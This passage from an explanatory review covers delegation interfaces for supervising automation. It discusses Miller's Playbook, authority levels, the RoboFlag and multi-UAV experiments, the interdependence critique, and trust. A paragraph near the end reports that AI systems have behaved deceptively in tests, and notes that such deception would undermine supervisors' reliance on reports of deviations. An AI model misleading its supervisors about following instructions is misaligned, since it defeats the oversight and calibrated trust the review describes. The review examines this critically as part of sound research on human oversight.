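Operators could not define new mission types in the prototype, and its designers had not fully worked out how to redirect aircraft already in the air. A human pilot who received a new mission while circling would know to skip the take-off, but in 2005 Miller still listed handling such cases as a problem for real-time versions. The figure of five selections counts only inputs, and Miller did not yet have rigorous tests of whether people performed better with the interface.

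### Levels of automation as tasks and authority

This prototype is hard to place on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale because the operator may dictate the route and let the planner choose the aircraft on one mission, then do the reverse on the next. In 2007, Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefined a level of automation as a pattern of tasks and authority, meaning who does which task and what they may do without asking.

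In his 2005 report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller described the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had proposed in 2000 as a coarse grouping of tasks. A designer could specify that the software decides how to point the sensors and reports its decisions to the operator, instead of stating that "information acquisition" is highly automated.

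In the same report, Miller added his own description of delegation along three dimensions, illustrated with a business trip. The first is abstraction. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" is a more abstract task than booking a non-stop flight through a named website. The second is aggregation, the amount of resources the subordinate controls, such as a $5,000 spending limit instead of a $100 one. The third is authority. An assistant who can simply hand over the tickets has more authority than one who must submit every choice for approval.

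Miller divided authority into seven levels. With full authority, the subordinate acts and need not report. At the next level, "inform", it acts but must report. "Override" lets the supervisor step in, and "approval" makes the subordinate wait for consent. "Recommend" leaves the final choice to the supervisor, who also decides whether the person or the machine carries it out. At the "monitor" level, the supervisor plans and the subordinate offers criticism. At the last level, the subordinate has no authority.

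A single task can mix several of these. Miller's example is a play called "Overfly target", which sends an aircraft close enough to a target to photograph it. He suggested that its subtasks might carry these levels:

| Subtask | Authority | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve airborne | Approval | The software proposes an aircraft and a way to get it airborne, then waits for consent. |
| Fly to target | Full | The software chooses the route and flies it, with no need to report. |
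| Photograph target | Recommend | The software proposes how to take the pictures, and the operator decides. |
| Destage | Inform | The software carries out the subtask and reports what it did. |

The software has a separate level of authority for each resource. It might be free to use an aircraft that belongs to the soldier's company but have to ask before using one that belongs to the battalion. Standing rules can also limit how much authority an operator can delegate. For example, a rule might require a person to approve every release of weapons, no matter how much freedom the software has to fly the aircraft.

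Miller counted a system as more automated if it moved up on any of the three dimensions. This works when the other dimensions stay the same, but it can't rank a system that photographs one target with full authority against one that plans a whole mission and needs approval at every step. A designer may not need that ranking, since knowing which subtasks need a person's consent is more useful.

A more serious drawback is that each extra setting gives a busy operator more to specify. Miller suggested default levels of authority for particular tasks and resources, which would remove some of that work. He had not yet built the scheme into Playbook. Playbook's planner could develop any plan within the operator's constraints, and it submitted the plan for approval before or while carrying it out.

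## Tests and limits of delegation interfaces

The first experimental evidence for Playbook came from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster, Miller and colleagues (2005) asked people to supervise up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. Participants used a simple form of Playbook that let them call plays or control the robots manually by setting waypoints.

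In the first of three experiments, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface raised their success rate and shortened the missions. The unpredictability makes this a reasonable test, because a formation that suits one kind of opponent may be wrong for the other, and the operator has to redirect several robots quickly.

The second experiment tested mixing plays with manual control. An operator might, for example, call a play for the whole team and then steer one robot around a defender. People performed best when they could use both, although they rated their workload slightly higher. This fits the trade-off that Miller and Parasuraman later drew as a triangle, since better performance came with extra work. It also supports the idea that operators should be able to add detail to a play instead of having to accept or reject it as it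 is.

For the third experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues built eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an instruction could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. People did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

The team also built a computer model of the operator's job as a network of small tasks, and ran it many times with random variation. The modelled differences in workload between interfaces closely matched those in the experiments. A designer could use such a model to compare interfaces before building them, at least for workload.

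### Delegation and the number of machines

The eight-robot result is a problem for anyone who hopes delegation will let one person command an ever larger fleet. The experiment compared more and less flexible ways of giving instructions, so it does not show that plays are useless with eight robots. But Playbook is supposed to offer flexibility, and Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, still wanted delegation to provide "all of the flexibility that a human supervisor has".

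One plausible explanation is that plays save time on instructing robots but much less on watching them. Suppose each robot needs ten seconds of watching per minute, plus five seconds of instruction under manual control or two with plays. Four robots would then take up the operator's whole minute under manual control but only 48 seconds with plays. Eight robots would need 120 seconds under manual control and 96 with plays, both more than the operator has, because watching alone would take 80 seconds.

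There are other possible explanations. A flexible interface gives the operator more options, and choosing among them takes time. The opposing team also grew with the operator's own, so a person with eight robots had sixteen to keep track of. The experiment therefore can't establish how many robots one person can manage at most, and a task with no opponent might allow more.

In practice the limit may be much lower. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cited modelling and simulation studies in which soldiers' main duties, such as radio communication and local security, severely limited their ability to supervise even one uninhabited vehicle. They expected over-reliance and loss of awareness to get worse as smaller teams supervised more robots.

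### Playbook with shared aircraft

Another way to handle a larger fleet is to add a second operator. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) tested this with six pairs of young men who shared either three or five simulated aircraft. None had military or flying experience, but all played video games for at least ten hours a week. In each pair, one man watched a building entrance downtown and the other watched a suburban road.

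They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones and answer chat messages. If a gun appeared on a military vehicle, they had to confirm it with a second aircraft's camera and then attack. They earned 50 points for a correct attack and lost 100 for attacking the wrong vehicle. The other tasks carried smaller rewards and penalties.

Each pair worked under three conditions. In one, they controlled the aircraft and cameras by hand. In another, they had extra camera tools, including one that linked the cameras of several aircraft to point at the same spot. In the Playbook condition, they had three plays, for watching a place, patrolling a route and preparing an attack.

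| Measure | By hand | Camera tools | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 61.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58.3% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy in attacking armed vehicles | 56.2% | 32.3% | 60.4% |
| Time to attack in the downtown area | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Chat messages answered | 64.4% | 54.4% | 54.8% |

Overall scores with Playbook and by hand were not statistically different, so Fern and colleagues were generous in summarising the results as better overall performance with Playbook. The clearer gains were in marking civilian vehicles and in the time to attack downtown, which Playbook roughly halved. Participants answered fewer chat messages with Playbook than when working by hand, though they answered them faster. Their workload ratings were about the same in all three conditions. With only six pairs, the experiment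 could easily have missed a real difference of five points in the overall score.

Participants in the experiment scored higher with five aircraft (61.7%) than with three (55.2%). If plays make a large fleet easier to manage, they should have helped more with five aircraft. Fern and colleagues found no such interaction in the overall score, although the step from three aircraft to five is small when two people share them.

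### Plays that do not fit

Fern and colleagues had expected plays to help most with the tasks they suited. One participant recommended plays for setting up surveillance but found the linked cameras more useful for attacks. No play covered answering chat messages, so operators had to find time to do that themselves.

Miller's group called the harder cases "non-optimal play environments", where no play exists for what the operator needs or the nearest one fits badly. They worried that people used to good plays might become complacent, expect too much of a poor one or lose practice at working without plays. If a soldier has called a play to patrol a road and the truck of interest turns onto a farm track, the aircraft may keep following the road as instructed. The soldier then has to notice this and steer by hand, perhaps for the first time in months.

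The second RoboFlag experiment suggests that designers should keep manual control available for situations where operators should not call a play. But manual control will not help much if operators have forgotten how to use it, so training with plays needs to include these situations.

### Pilots' preferences

In 2021, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa applied Playbook to a future airline-style cockpit in which a single pilot would fly with an "autonomous teammate" that shares tasks, authority and responsibility. Twenty pilots evaluated an interface for calling and changing plays during flight. They preferred it because it improved collaboration with the software. In interviews, they also stressed that the software should communicate in a human-like way to help them make decisions.

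Pilots' opinions of a system are weak evidence of how well they perform with it, though the opinions still matter because pilots may refuse to use a system they dislike. In the shared-aircraft experiment, participants gave the camera tools and the plays the same average usefulness rating, 6.75 out of 7, but scored 47.5% with the tools and 66.2% with the plays. They did significantly better with no aid than with the tools.

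### Who should change the division of work

These experiments compared delegation with manual control or more restricted interfaces. They do not show whether adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the division of work, is better than adaptive automation, in which the system changes it.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin worked on remotely operated robots for which either the operator or the software could change how much the robot did by itself. They ran two experiments inspired by disaster response, one in simulation and one with a real robot. Navigation was better when the operator could switch between modes than with a single mode such as pure remote control. This is good evidence for letting the operator choose the mode, but it does not show that the software should never change it.

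Parasuraman himself, writing with Barnes and Cosenzo, called the evidence from RoboFlag preliminary and asked whether the benefits would hold under high workload and stress. This is a serious doubt, because soldiers most need help under fire, when they have the least time to ask for it. The three thought some form of adaptive system would suit such uneven work particularly well. They noted that in several simulation studies, automation that switched itself on had improved the operator's awareness, contrary to fears that it would damage it, but they were unsure whether this would be true in practice.

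One of their recommendations avoids part of the problem by having operators specify, before a mission, the conditions under which automation should take over. A soldier might decide at base that the software should identify targets whenever radio traffic passes a certain level. The soldier then delegates the decision while there is time to think about it, and is less likely to be surprised when the software acts. But the soldier still has to foresee the right conditions.

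### The interdependence objection

A more basic objection is that dividing up tasks, whoever does it, is the wrong way to think about joint work. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argued that approaches such as supervisory control and adaptive automation focus on how independent a machine should be. They wanted designers to start with interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine need from each other.

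Some of this dependence is unavoidable, as when software cannot act until a person approves. Johnson and colleagues were more interested in "soft" interdependence, which covers help that is useful but not necessary. For example, teammates tell each other that they are running late or that it has started to rain. Each could finish the job without hearing this, but the team works better for it. Johnson and colleagues suspected that such help separates great teams from good ones.

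They propose listing, for each step of a job, what the person and the automation each do and what each needs from the other. When software recommends an action, for example, the person may need its reasons and level of confidence, and the software may need the person's preferences. If a designer lets the software choose an action without first being asked for options, the usual scale shows only a higher level of automation. The list also shows that the person no longer sees the alternatives and has lost a chance to direct the choice.

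Johnson and colleagues also pointed out that the steps on the scale may not be in order of power. Software that only lists options appears to have little authority, but it may in effect control the decision if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn what was left out.

They did not mention Playbook, and some of their criticism does not apply to it. Miller and Parasuraman had already replaced the single scale with a description of tasks and authority. Playbook's planner also alerts the operator when a plan will not work, which is a form of mutual support. But instructions still go mainly from the operator to the automation, and the designer has to decide what useful information the automation should send back.

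Miller made his strongest case for hierarchy in 2014, though not as a direct reply. He accepted that delegation is hierarchical and not "truly networked", but defended it by arguing that many human organisations work this way and that many people expect and want to deal with complex machines in the same way. He also allowed for negotiation. Discussing a plan with a subordinate takes longer than calling a play, but the supervisor understands better what will happen, and the plan may improve.

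This narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Miller held that a subordinate is not responsible for catching an instruction that will have bad consequences, although doing so would be helpful. Suppose a soldier sends an aircraft along a valley, forgetting that there is a gun there. On Miller's account, the aircraft has done its job if it flies the route. Johnson and colleagues would have the designer ask beforehand what information the aircraft might have that the soldier needs.

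Their approach seems better on this point, because the person giving the instruction often has too little time to check it. But an aircraft that reports everything that might be useful will interrupt as badly as the impatient aid in the engine-fault experiment. Johnson and colleagues offered an argument and a method of analysis but no experiment, so it remains unclear how much extra communication is worth the interruptions.

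### Instructions as a standard for trust

Miller's 2014 paper also connects delegation with trust. People can trust a machine to help achieve their goals only if they can tell whether it is doing so, and an instruction makes those goals explicit. Miller compared the instruction to a contract. If the subordinate stays within what the supervisor delegated, the supervisor will not blame it for the result.

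Suppose a soldier tells an aircraft to photograph a bridge from the north by noon, and the pictures arrive late and show the south side. The instruction gives the soldier a standard for judging the pictures, so the soldier can see two specific failures and look for their causes. The aircraft may not have received the whole message, the software may have interpreted "from the north" differently, or the aircraft may have been unable to get there in time. Over many such tasks, the soldier learns which aircraft to trust with which jobs.

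The instruction also helps determine what the machine should report. Miller's example is a senior anaesthetist who supervises several others during operations. The anaesthetist wants to review each plan at the start and hear occasional updates, but a serious departure from the plan justifies an interruption. Software could use a delegated plan in the same way to decide which messages are urgent. The Communications Scheduler had relied on people to decide this in advance.

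Miller claimed that delegation gives supervisors some, but not all, of the knowledge they need for well-calibrated trust. It helps them understand how and why the machine behaves as it does, and so should help them reach an accurate judgement sooner. This is plausible, but the RoboFlag results do not establish it, since they concern performance and workload. Testing it would require measuring whether operators who delegate become better at predicting when the machine will fail.

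The argument also assumes that the subordinate is honest. Miller thought delegation to machines had an advantage here, because machines "(to date at least)" never intentionally misled a supervisor about following instructions while pursuing other ends. He was right to add the qualification, because AI systems have since behaved deceptively in tests. Such deception need not involve the hidden aims Miller had in mind, but it makes "never" an unsafe assumption. Deception would also undermine the reporting of deviations, because the supervisor depends on the subordinate for many of those reports.

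### What instructions leave unsaid

Miller acknowledged that his account of delegation and trust was "a bit too rosy", because even an honest subordinate can follow an instruction in a way that nobody wanted. Supervisors cannot state every limit, because an instruction that covered every possibility would amount to a computer program and take about as long to write. They rely instead on what Miller called a backplane, the unstated rules, priorities and conventions that people use to interpret an instruction.

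Miller again used the example of the Hail Mary pass. Shooting the opposing players might help the pass succeed, but no captain has to tell the team not to do it, and Miller noted that even the rule book generally doesn't need to ban guns from the field. The players already know the rules of the game and of their society.

The backplane can also justify departing from an instruction. If a quarterback told to throw a Hail Mary cannot make the pass, he may sensibly run with the ball instead, because he knows that the team wants to move forward. An instruction is therefore a useful but incomplete standard for judging a subordinate, since a supervisor who used it alone would count this good decision as a failure.

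Engineers have long built parts of a backplane into machines. Oil refineries and nuclear power plants have fail-safe behaviours that apply whatever the controller commands. Some uninhabited aircraft return to a set point if they lose the control signal, or raise an alert at "bingo" fuel, the level at which they need to head home. Miller wanted delegation interfaces to make more use of such limits. If a play would take an aircraft down to bingo fuel, the software should warn the operator before starting it. If a plan would probably destroy the aircraft, the software should ask for confirmation, since a commander might occasionally intend to sacrifice it.

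Such checks cover only the limits a designer has thought of, and Miller considered a full and consistent set very hard to write down. Operators still have to learn from experience what assumptions are built into a machine. Delegation can make this easier by narrowing what they need to watch for, but they may still misjudge how the machine will fill in the details they leave unspecified.
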